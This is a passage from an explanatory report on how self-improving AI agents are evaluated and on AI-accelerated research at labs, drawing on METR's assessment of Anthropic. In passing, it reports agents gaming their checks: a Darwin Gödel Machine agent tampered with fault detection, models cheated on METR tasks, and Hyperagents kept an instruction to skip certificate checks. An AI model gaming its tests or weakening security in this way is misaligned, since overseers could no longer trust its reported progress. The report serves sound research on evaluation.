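Task tests may become more valuable as improvement continues. The first accepted update brought that run to 81.7%, and the other four together added only 5 points. Ren and colleagues expect that once an agent has fixed the faults that are easy to see in its code, the remaining ones will depend more on how it behaves during tasks. Reading code is least likely to reveal such faults.

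### What changes and what stays fixed

The systems differ in which parts they can rewrite and in where the judgement comes from:

| System | What changes | What guides selection | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERA | Its models of the world and of itself | Success of predictions and goals | The part that manages motivations |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that makes improvements | Scores of the solutions it generates | The language model |
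| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | The agent's code | Benchmark scores, cost and time | The language models and the utility formula |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark scores and number of children | The language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark scores across a clade | The language model and the benchmark |
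| AIDE² | The inner research agent | A score hidden from that agent | The hidden score |
| ELITE | The agent's code | The language model's judgement and scripts that check the code | The language model, the scripts and the search procedure |

The coding agents improve only the software around a language model, which itself stays the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities therefore limit what such an agent can do. The software can give the model better tools and more attempts, but these help less once the model has what it needs. However, the evolved agent can directly use a model that someone else has improved, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

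Newer systems can modify more of the improvement loop. Hyperagents, another system that Zhou and colleagues review, can modify both the agent that solves tasks and the meta-agent that proposes improvements. One improvement can then lead to another more easily, but a bad change to the meta-agent can also affect every later proposal. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further and changes its evaluation criteria during the search. Ren and colleagues cite it as a system that still relies on evidence from tasks. Since its criteria can change, the designer needs a benchmark outside the search to tell whether a higher score means better agents.

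## How tests come to accept bad changes

A system that keeps whatever scores well on a benchmark can end up with useless or harmful changes. A modified version may score higher because it got lucky, because the search fitted it to the particular tasks in the test, or because the test rewards something other than what the designer wants. These errors need different remedies. For example, a larger test reduces the effect of luck, but if the test rewards the wrong thing, making it larger will only make it reward that thing more consistently.

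### Luck

Suppose two versions of an agent would each solve half of all the tasks they might meet. If each attempts 60 tasks, their scores will usually differ, and the standard error of the difference (its typical size) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9 percentage points. A rule that accepts any higher score would accept a candidate that is no better about 46% of the time. It would accept a candidate that is really five points worse about 26% of the time, whereas the system in the earlier worked example could afford a false acceptance rate of only about 4%.

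A designer can control these errors by fixing two rates in advance. The significance level is the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, and the power is the chance of accepting one that is better by a given amount $d$. With a level of 5%, a power of 80% and a pass rate near 50%, each version has to attempt about

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.645+0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

tasks, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two rates.

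| True gain | Tasks for each version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 |
| 5 points | 1,240 |
| 2 points | 7,700 |
| 1 point | 30,900 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. Testing therefore requires many more tasks as a system runs out of large improvements to find.

These figures assume that the two versions attempt different tasks. If they attempt the same ones, only tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. When their results differ on 10% of tasks, detecting a five-point gain takes about 245 tasks, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 6,200.

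The 5% level also applies to each test separately. If a system tests 100 useless candidates, about five will pass, and the chance that none will is less than 1%. Setting the level at 0.05% for each test would keep the chance of any false acceptance across all 100 below 5%, but detecting a five-point gain would then take about 3,400 tasks for each version instead of 1,240.

Choosing the version with the highest score also exaggerates progress. If 100 versions each have a true success rate of 50%, the best score among them on a 60-task test will be about 66% by luck alone.

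*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a program-writing system that used a "greedy rule". The rule accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version on a sample of validation tasks (the tasks used for choosing between versions). One accepted change told the agent to consider, before finishing, whether its program would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, the average share of test cases passed rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, with four problems improving and two getting worse. On 300 separate problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

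One of those problems asked for the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year, given two days off a week. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks. The changed agent's program ignored leftover days when calculating the maximum, which worked for that example but failed four of the five test cases.

### Fitting the system to the test

When a system uses the same tasks many times, it can get lucky, but it can also learn the answers from its scores. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a system that knows nothing about the subject gets 50 right. In each round it changes one answer and keeps the change if its total score rises. Once it has tried changing every answer, it scores 100%, but it would still get only about half of any new questions right.

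Every comparison in this example was accurate, since each accepted change improved the score on those questions. The system never saw the answers, but it learned them from which of its changes were kept or rejected. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed this general problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Ordinary statistical guarantees assume that an analyst chose what to test before looking at the data, and they can fail when earlier results guide later choices. Dwork and colleagues showed that a test set can stay reliable for longer if the analyst receives only limited, deliberately noisy information about it.

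A self-improving agent often gets far more information than a total score, because it reads records of its failures to propose the next change. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case where an agent used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to judge them. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After ten rounds, the average score on the 20 questions had risen by 24.4 points. On 100 separate questions, the average gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent scored 2.2 points below where it started.

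In one round, the agent failed a question about a Lady Gaga remix album and stored the question with its correct answer. When the same question came up again, the agent used the stored answer and scored full marks, so the greedy rule accepted the change. A later question about a South Korean band's first album also contained the word "album", so the agent retrieved the same memory. This changed how the system selected evidence and made it drop the article that showed who had formed the band. Across the separate questions, the change lowered 13 scores and raised none.

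### Acceptance rules that limit errors

Gao and colleagues propose a stricter rule called TRUST. It asks whether there is enough evidence that a candidate is not worse than the current version by a set tolerance, which they put at 10 points in their main experiments. Each round goes as follows:

1. Set the error level $\alpha$ for this round's test, before seeing any of its results.
2. Give the candidate and the current version the same randomly chosen tasks, up to 40 from a pool of 200.
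3. Start the evidence at 1 and multiply it by a factor after each task.
4. Accept the candidate if the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, and otherwise keep the current version.

If $D$ is the candidate's score on a task minus the current version's, the factor is

$$1+\eta\,\frac{Y-u}{u}, \qquad Y=\frac{1+D}{2}.$$

Here $\eta$ controls how much one task can change the evidence, and $u$ is 0.45 for a tolerance of 10 points, or slightly more if the system might have used the task before. With $\eta = 0.5$ and new tasks, the evidence grows by 61% when only the candidate succeeds, grows by 6% when the versions tie, and halves when only the current version succeeds. A tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour because TRUST tolerates a small loss.

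By default, the first of 30 rounds has $\alpha = 0.01$, so the evidence must reach 100. At this value of $\eta$, a candidate with no losses in 40 tasks needs six wins, and one with two losses may need ten. TRUST itself averages the evidence from four values of $\eta$.

For an unacceptable candidate, the expected evidence is at most 1, so the chance that the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. TRUST uses this to limit the share of accepted changes that are unacceptable. It starts with an error budget of 0.30, and each test uses $\alpha/(R+1)$ of it, where $R$ is the number of changes accepted so far. A false acceptance is a smaller share of a longer list, so the same amount of budget allows a more lenient test after each acceptance. A language model also recommends using more of the budget on promising candidates, but the guarantee holds even if its recommendations are poor.

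The guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more. It doesn't cover smaller losses, so a system could accept five changes that each lower the true score by nine points, and none would count as an error.

It also depends on the assumption that reusing tasks inflates an unacceptable candidate's score by no more than a fixed allowance. In the main experiments, the allowance is two points of score difference. Gao and colleagues don't explain how to find the right value from data. In the extreme HotpotQA test, the gap between the two sets of questions grew by an average of nearly three points a round, though that test reused far fewer tasks.

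The main experiments paired three benchmarks with two language models, making six settings, and included five runs of each acceptance rule in each setting. The results were measured on 300 separate tasks. One of the three rules, PACE, limits the chance of a false acceptance in each round but not over the whole run. The other two are versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, which does limit it over the whole run.

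| Acceptance rule | Average gain, in points | Share of accepted changes that brought no gain | Share of improving candidates accepted | Largest fall during a run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first version | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, second version | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
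| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the greedy rule, but its average gain was only about one point higher, and the greedy rule gained more in two of the six settings. The experiment somewhat favored the greedy rule because Gao and colleagues gave the initial agent deliberate faults, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title it saw. Repairing faults like these brings large gains that can outweigh many small mistakes. The stricter rules would probably have a bigger advantage in a longer run, after the system had made the obvious repairs.

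TRUST also depends heavily on its tolerance. When Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance in one setting, the system accepted no changes at zero. At 15 points, 58% of the changes it accepted brought no gain.

### The cost of avoiding every mistake

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted so little in this comparison because 40 tasks are too few for the guarantee it offers. Under one of Wu and colleagues' bounds, a candidate in the first round would have to score more than 32 points above the current version. By the tenth round, which gets a smaller share of the error allowance, the required lead would be 47 points.

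In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a system chose settings for a program that calculates integrals. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight pairs of results, 76.5% of runs included at least one false acceptance. Wu and colleagues' method made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%. But it used nearly nine times as many comparisons, and an ordinary 5% test on each candidate did equally well with slightly fewer.

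In the synthetic experiments, the ordinary test made at least one false acceptance in 3% to 4% of runs, compared with about 0.2% for the method. Nearly all the mistakes the method prevented were changes that had no effect. It also rejected some useful changes, and its final results were worse than the ordinary test's in all four settings. Trying to prevent every mistake can therefore do more harm than the mistakes would have, though the method could still be worthwhile if it prevented a single disastrous change.

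A 2026 revision of the paper adds a short test on a real image classifier. The system proposed lower learning rates (smaller adjustments at each training step), then tested the trained candidates on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The first candidate gained 11.7 points in development and 11.9 in the separate test, so the system kept it. The second gained 0.4 points in development but nothing in the separate test, so the system rejected it. A greedy rule based on the development score would have accepted both.

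In the revision, Wu and colleagues also describe their earlier training runs as exploratory, because the records don't show that the accepted changes passed valid tests. On one image benchmark, they had reported a difference of 5.5 points using a different baseline, but a matched comparison gives 1.5 points.

### Changes that make later learning harder

All these rules depend on whether the new version performs better now. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers a change that improves performance but leaves the system less able to learn reliably afterwards, which it calls the utility-learning tension. In its model, an agent changes itself only after proving that the change immediately increases its utility. But utility can include how well the agent fits the examples it has already seen, and an agent can often fit them better by allowing itself more complicated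 models.

The difficulty is that a sufficiently flexible set of models will include one that fits the examples by accident. Suppose an agent has 1,000 random examples and a fixed list of $M$ models to choose from. With 95% probability, every model's score on the examples is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40M)}{2\times 1000}}$$

of its true score. For 1,000 models this is about 7 points, but for $10^{100}$ models it is about 34. An agent that keeps expanding the list can therefore find better and better scores that mean less and less.

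According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a self-modifying agent keeps its general learning guarantees only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the models it could eventually reach. The paper applies this result to human oversight. People correct an AI system with a limited number of examples, and a system that can no longer generalise from them may follow each correction without learning its purpose.

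TRUST and the Statistical Gödel Machine might accept such a change, because it may improve present performance on fresh tasks. The original Gödel machine's target theorem would include the damage to later learning. However, these learning guarantees must hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often do well on new data even when bounds of this kind are too weak to explain it, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn.

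### Tests that reward the wrong thing

A change can pass many fresh tasks and still be useless if the score measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues saw an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine do well on a check by interfering with how the check detected a fault, without fixing the fault. Some apparent speed-ups from AIDE² turned out to be false. Decades earlier, a heuristic in Eurisko had exploited its ratings in much the same way by crediting itself.

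Trying more candidates makes such failures more likely. Suppose one candidate in 100 exploits a flaw in the test and scores 100%, while the rest score between 40% and 70%. A system that tries 10 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding an exploit, but one that tries 300 has about a 95% chance. A system that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will keep an exploit whenever it finds one.

*Veritas* (2026) points out that systems that rewrite their own code generally rely on a verifier, a program written in advance to judge each attempt. These systems have no other way to tell whether they have succeeded, so they treat the verifier's flaws as part of the task. Benchmark verifiers have such flaws even after expensive expert review. A coding agent could write verifiers much faster than people can, but it normally checks its work by running tests, and a new verifier has no tests.

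A verifier may also fail to check something important, even if it contains no mistakes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of the tasks given to the Hyperagents system used websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally reject. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

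People can also disagree about what a test should count as success. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours), depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If the previous version had a horizon of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would count as a large improvement under two of these scoring rules and a large decline under the third.

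Cheating may show skill at finding flaws, so none of the rules is right for every purpose. But a self-improving system that gets credit for cheating will tend to keep changes that make it better at cheating.

### Remedies and their limits

Hiding the test tasks prevents a system from storing the answers directly, as the HotpotQA agent did. Information about the tasks still leaks more slowly through decisions to keep or reject changes, so designers also have to replace the tasks from time to time. The Statistical Gödel Machine must settle on a candidate before drawing the examples for its final test. Fresh examples take a lot of work when people have to write or check them. Hidden tasks also don't help if they have the same flaws as the visible ones.

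An independent evaluator can catch mistakes that the system would miss. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, its data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that candidates cannot change. Their guarantee doesn't cover changes to that layer, so a system that revises its own tests needs a separate argument for each revision. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that a system may reinforce its evaluator's blind spots if it revises the evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected.

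Another language model is a less independent judge than it seems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports that such judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. If a judge wrongly accepted 20% of bad changes, the system in the earlier worked example would get worse unless more than about a fifth of its proposals were good.

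Rollback limits the damage from a false acceptance only after somebody notices the mistake. In the Hyperagents experiment, nothing in the benchmark score indicated a need to roll back. Rollback also doesn't remove a fault that has already spread to other systems through copied tools or training data, or recover the time the system spent building on the bad change.

Formal checkers avoid most of these problems because a correct checker rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many a system submits. But somebody has to state the required property formally, and if that statement is wrong, the checker will still accept a program that satisfies it. A system that accepts only proven changes, as a Gödel machine does, would also miss useful changes it can't prove. Formal checking is therefore most useful for narrow requirements, such as whether a new version keeps a particular security check, and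 tests have to cover the rest.

### Do gains follow the reliability of the evaluator?

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 and ranked the evaluators from most to least reliable:

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Apply to few tasks |
| Results of running code | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Incorrect programs can pass |
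| Learned judges | Reward models, language models used as judges | Limited by the judge's own ability, and systems learn to exploit them |
| The system's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | Easiest to game |

The survey finds that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tend to use evaluators near the top of this ranking. It describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It doesn't put the size of the gains and the reliability of the evaluators on common scales, so it can't show how much improvement a better evaluator would bring.

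The pattern could also have other causes. Mathematics and programming have the most reliable evaluators, but language models may improve faster in those fields for other reasons, such as better training data. Gains are easier to demonstrate where answers are easy to check, so equal progress in creative writing might not show up in the papers. Most of the papers were a few months old, and only one person checked their classification.

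The Mirror Loop study, described by Chen and colleagues, supports a causal explanation more directly. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. Adding one outside check in the third round restored progress.

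But a reliable evaluator isn't always necessary. The survey includes a method that improved a model's programming by training it on its own unverified answers. The ELITE agent also improved when a language model chose among its changes, though it needed scripts to reject broken code as well. Chen and colleagues say it is still unknown how far such gains can go without a verifier.

Self-generated judgements are riskier when the same model produces both the answers and the reward for them, because training can make the model more confident without making it more accurate. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, rewards based on a model's confidence favoured its most confident mistakes, so training made those mistakes more likely.

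The ranking also applies only after somebody has chosen what to evaluate. Chen and colleagues note that a system can have an honest evaluator and make steady progress on a question that is no longer worth answering. Its scores would not reveal this, because they measure progress on the question, not its importance.

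## Who selects improvements in AI companies, and how this limits speed

In the companies that build the most capable AI models, people still make most decisions about which questions are worth answering. Research at these companies follows the same loop as agents that edit their own code, but each round takes longer and involves several separate judgements instead of one acceptance rule.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a new mixture of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone must first decide whether to spend computing time on the idea. A small training run and some benchmarks then suggest whether it works, and the researcher decides whether to trust the results. If the improvement looks real, a reviewer checks the code and a larger run tests whether the effect holds at larger scale. Finally, the people in charge of the next model decide whether to include the change.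 AI models now do much of the work between these decisions and have started to make some of the decisions too.

### Writing code and choosing what to keep

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work into engineering and research. In engineering, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers set the goal and often leave the method to Claude. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic thinks people are still better at three kinds of selection: choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

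OpenAI (2026) describes a similar division of work in *Research acceleration*. In September it announced an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index suggests that this division is shifting toward AI. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the rating.

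The amount of code a company writes is a poor guide to how fast its research moves. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the figure still implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, if a line of code is as valuable as before. He notes that others at METR disagree.

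A comment on Kwa's note covers the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, even instant coding would only let them finish twice as many projects, and so produce twice as much code. For the amount of code to rise eightfold, other work could have taken at most an eighth of their time. So either the proportions are not fixed, or much of the new code does jobs that were not worth an engineer's time before.

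Anthropic gives an example of the second kind of code. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company hadn't considered them worth four years of anyone's work. People can save a great deal of time on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who use AI tools.

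More code also means more to check, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so adding Claude improves on human review alone, though the gain may be smaller for code that Claude wrote itself.

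Tests alone can't adequately replace review. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved a lot since then, and many Anthropic employees, though not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

### How well models choose

Anthropic tested models' research judgement using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April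 2026 won 64%.

These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so the test favoured the models. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Together, the two results give a rough idea of what would happen if a model made every decision. Let $q$ be the share of human decisions with room for improvement. The model would then win

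$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

of all comparisons, which exceeds half only if $q$ is above 68%. This calculation ignores how much better or worse each choice was, and it relies on Claude as the judge. It suggests that the April model would have been useful for second opinions but not yet a good replacement for the researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement over a whole project by giving them the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but they settled on a direction early, before they had good reason to prefer it, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents failed at selection rather than execution.

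Agents do much better when somebody supplies a score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run faster while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting program was, but the comparison between models and people is fair.

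A second experiment left more of the choices to the agents. Anthropic asked them how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and they proposed and designed every test themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

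However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always tell which of their ideas worked. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) also used problems where they could score success. They asked automated researchers to mitigate ten alignment failures, which are ways a model departs from what its designers intended. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to judge for themselves what would make a good paper, which probably explains much of the difference between these results.

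### The speed limit

If people remain responsible for selection, they limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, of which selection takes two. If AI makes the other work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 weeks and the cycle takes 2.8. Research then goes about 3.6 times as fast, and selection takes up 71% of the cycle instead of 20%. Even if the other work took no time, the cycle would still take two weeks, so research could never go more than five times as fast.

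More generally, if selection takes a share $s$ of the original cycle and becomes $v$ times faster, while everything else becomes $r$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{v}+\dfrac{1-s}{r}}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it to explain its own trouble with code review. With $s = 20\%$, it gives:

| Speed-up of the other work | Selection no faster | Selection twice as fast | Selection five times as fast |
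|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.3 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Once the other work is ten times faster, speeding it up further hardly helps unless selection also speeds up. At that point, doubling the speed of selection helps more than making the other work another ten times faster.

### Whether selection can speed up too

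Those who expect rapid progress can reply that selection can get faster. Better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. If a team tests ten ideas for each one that works, and a model helps it choose so that one in five works, the team needs half as many tests. Researchers can also learn to predict the result of a large training run from several small ones. Tests that use less compute also let a company try many ideas at once instead of arguing about which to try first.

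Anthropic makes a related argument about research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. It accepts that today's training methods may never produce good taste. But it argues that most progress in AI is incremental and consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that few of these steps need great insight. Models might also learn taste eventually, as they learned to explain jokes after a period of doing it badly.

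This reply is strong for effects that show up in small experiments, but some effects don't. Anthropic's result on weak supervisors did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it deploys, so the small experiment was misleading about larger models. Other effects appear only after deployment, when millions of people use a model in ways no test covered. Anthropic itself observes that greater intelligence cannot reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades.

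Even a small part of the cycle that cannot be shortened limits the overall speed-up. Suppose that full-scale runs and experience after deployment make up only 5% of the original cycle, and that everything else, including the rest of selection, becomes ten times faster. The whole cycle is then about 6.9 times faster, and the speed-up can never exceed 20 times, however fast the rest becomes. That limit is much higher than five, so the result depends heavily on how much of selection has to wait for full-scale runs and deployment.

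Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Another comment on Kwa's note describes the same problem in product development, where coding agents let a team test more ideas at lower cost, but about the same share turn out to be good. The team then finds more good ideas, but someone also has to reject more bad ones.

A company can always speed up selection by shortening a review, skipping a large experiment or trusting a benchmark it would once have checked. This makes the cycle faster but raises the false acceptance rate, and the company may not notice the harm until much later. The time a company spends on selection is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing how many bad changes it accepts.

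### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by outsiders. Between mid-August and late October, METR's staff examined internal data on training, computing power and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

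Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

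That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup, because people can also find better ways to train and use models. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and it seemed to come from people developing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

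METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other causes contributed more in late 2025. Employees told METR that the gain came mainly from people working with AI, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Employees' own estimates are much higher than twofold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked exactly what the poll question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated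 answers. By the autumn, users of the most capable internal model were reporting about twelvefold gains in informal polls.

The speed limit might explain part of the gap. If AI made some of the work twelve times faster, left the rest unchanged, and doubled the overall speed, the unchanged part would have taken about 45% of the original cycle. But the polls are too rough for this to be a measurement, and harder problems or a shortage of computing power for experiments would have a similar effect.

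Another reason for caution is that the index consists largely of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. These are the easiest tasks to select for, because researchers can quickly see which changes raise the score. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define. The tests are also falling behind the models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

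Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which is right.

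Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public with an estimate that ranges from a modest speed-up to a very large one, and without the evidence that could narrow it.

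### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has its own definition of dramatic acceleration, in its policy on which precautions to take as its models become more capable. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the change, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

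In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

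METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

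The definitions allow both views. METR compared recent progress with the average over a fixed period, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Suppose a company's score now rises by 30 points a year, after an average of 15 over the earlier period. That is twice the earlier average, but if the company had once sustained 18 points a year, it would be only 1.7 times the previous best. METR lists an unusually slow early period at Anthropic as one reason its own estimate might be too high.

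The result also depends on how much of the speedup AI caused. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, then AI alone has raised it by a factor of about 1.8. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the policy covers capabilities overall. Each of these differences could move the result across the threshold of two, but none is as large as the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The disagreement over whether the figure is slightly below or above two therefore matters less than the agreement between Anthropic and METR that it is well above one.

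### The strength of the feedback loop

A doubling of pace could be the start of a much greater acceleration or most of the gain there will be. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of whether AI's effect on AI research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

In the simplest version, more capable models speed up research, but each further improvement takes more research than the last, as in Thorstad's example of the fishing pond. Acceleration sustains itself only while the first effect is larger than the second.

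Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months. Each doubling then makes all research work except selection twice as fast, and the next doubling needs 20% more research. Selection takes 20% of the original cycle. In one case it never gets faster, and in the other it speeds up along with everything else:

| Doubling | Months if selection never speeds up | Months if selection speeds up too |
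|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Third | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Fourth | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Sixth | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Seventh | 7.6 | 0.6 |

If selection never speeds up, progress is almost twice as fast by the fourth doubling and then slows down again, because research can go at most five times as fast while the problems keep getting harder. If selection speeds up too, each doubling takes 60% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months. Progress reaches about twice its initial pace at some point in both cases, so an estimate like METR's cannot show which case applies.

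Cotra's post includes what she calls a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. This resembles the second case. METR's findings give the extrapolation some support for the near future, since METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.
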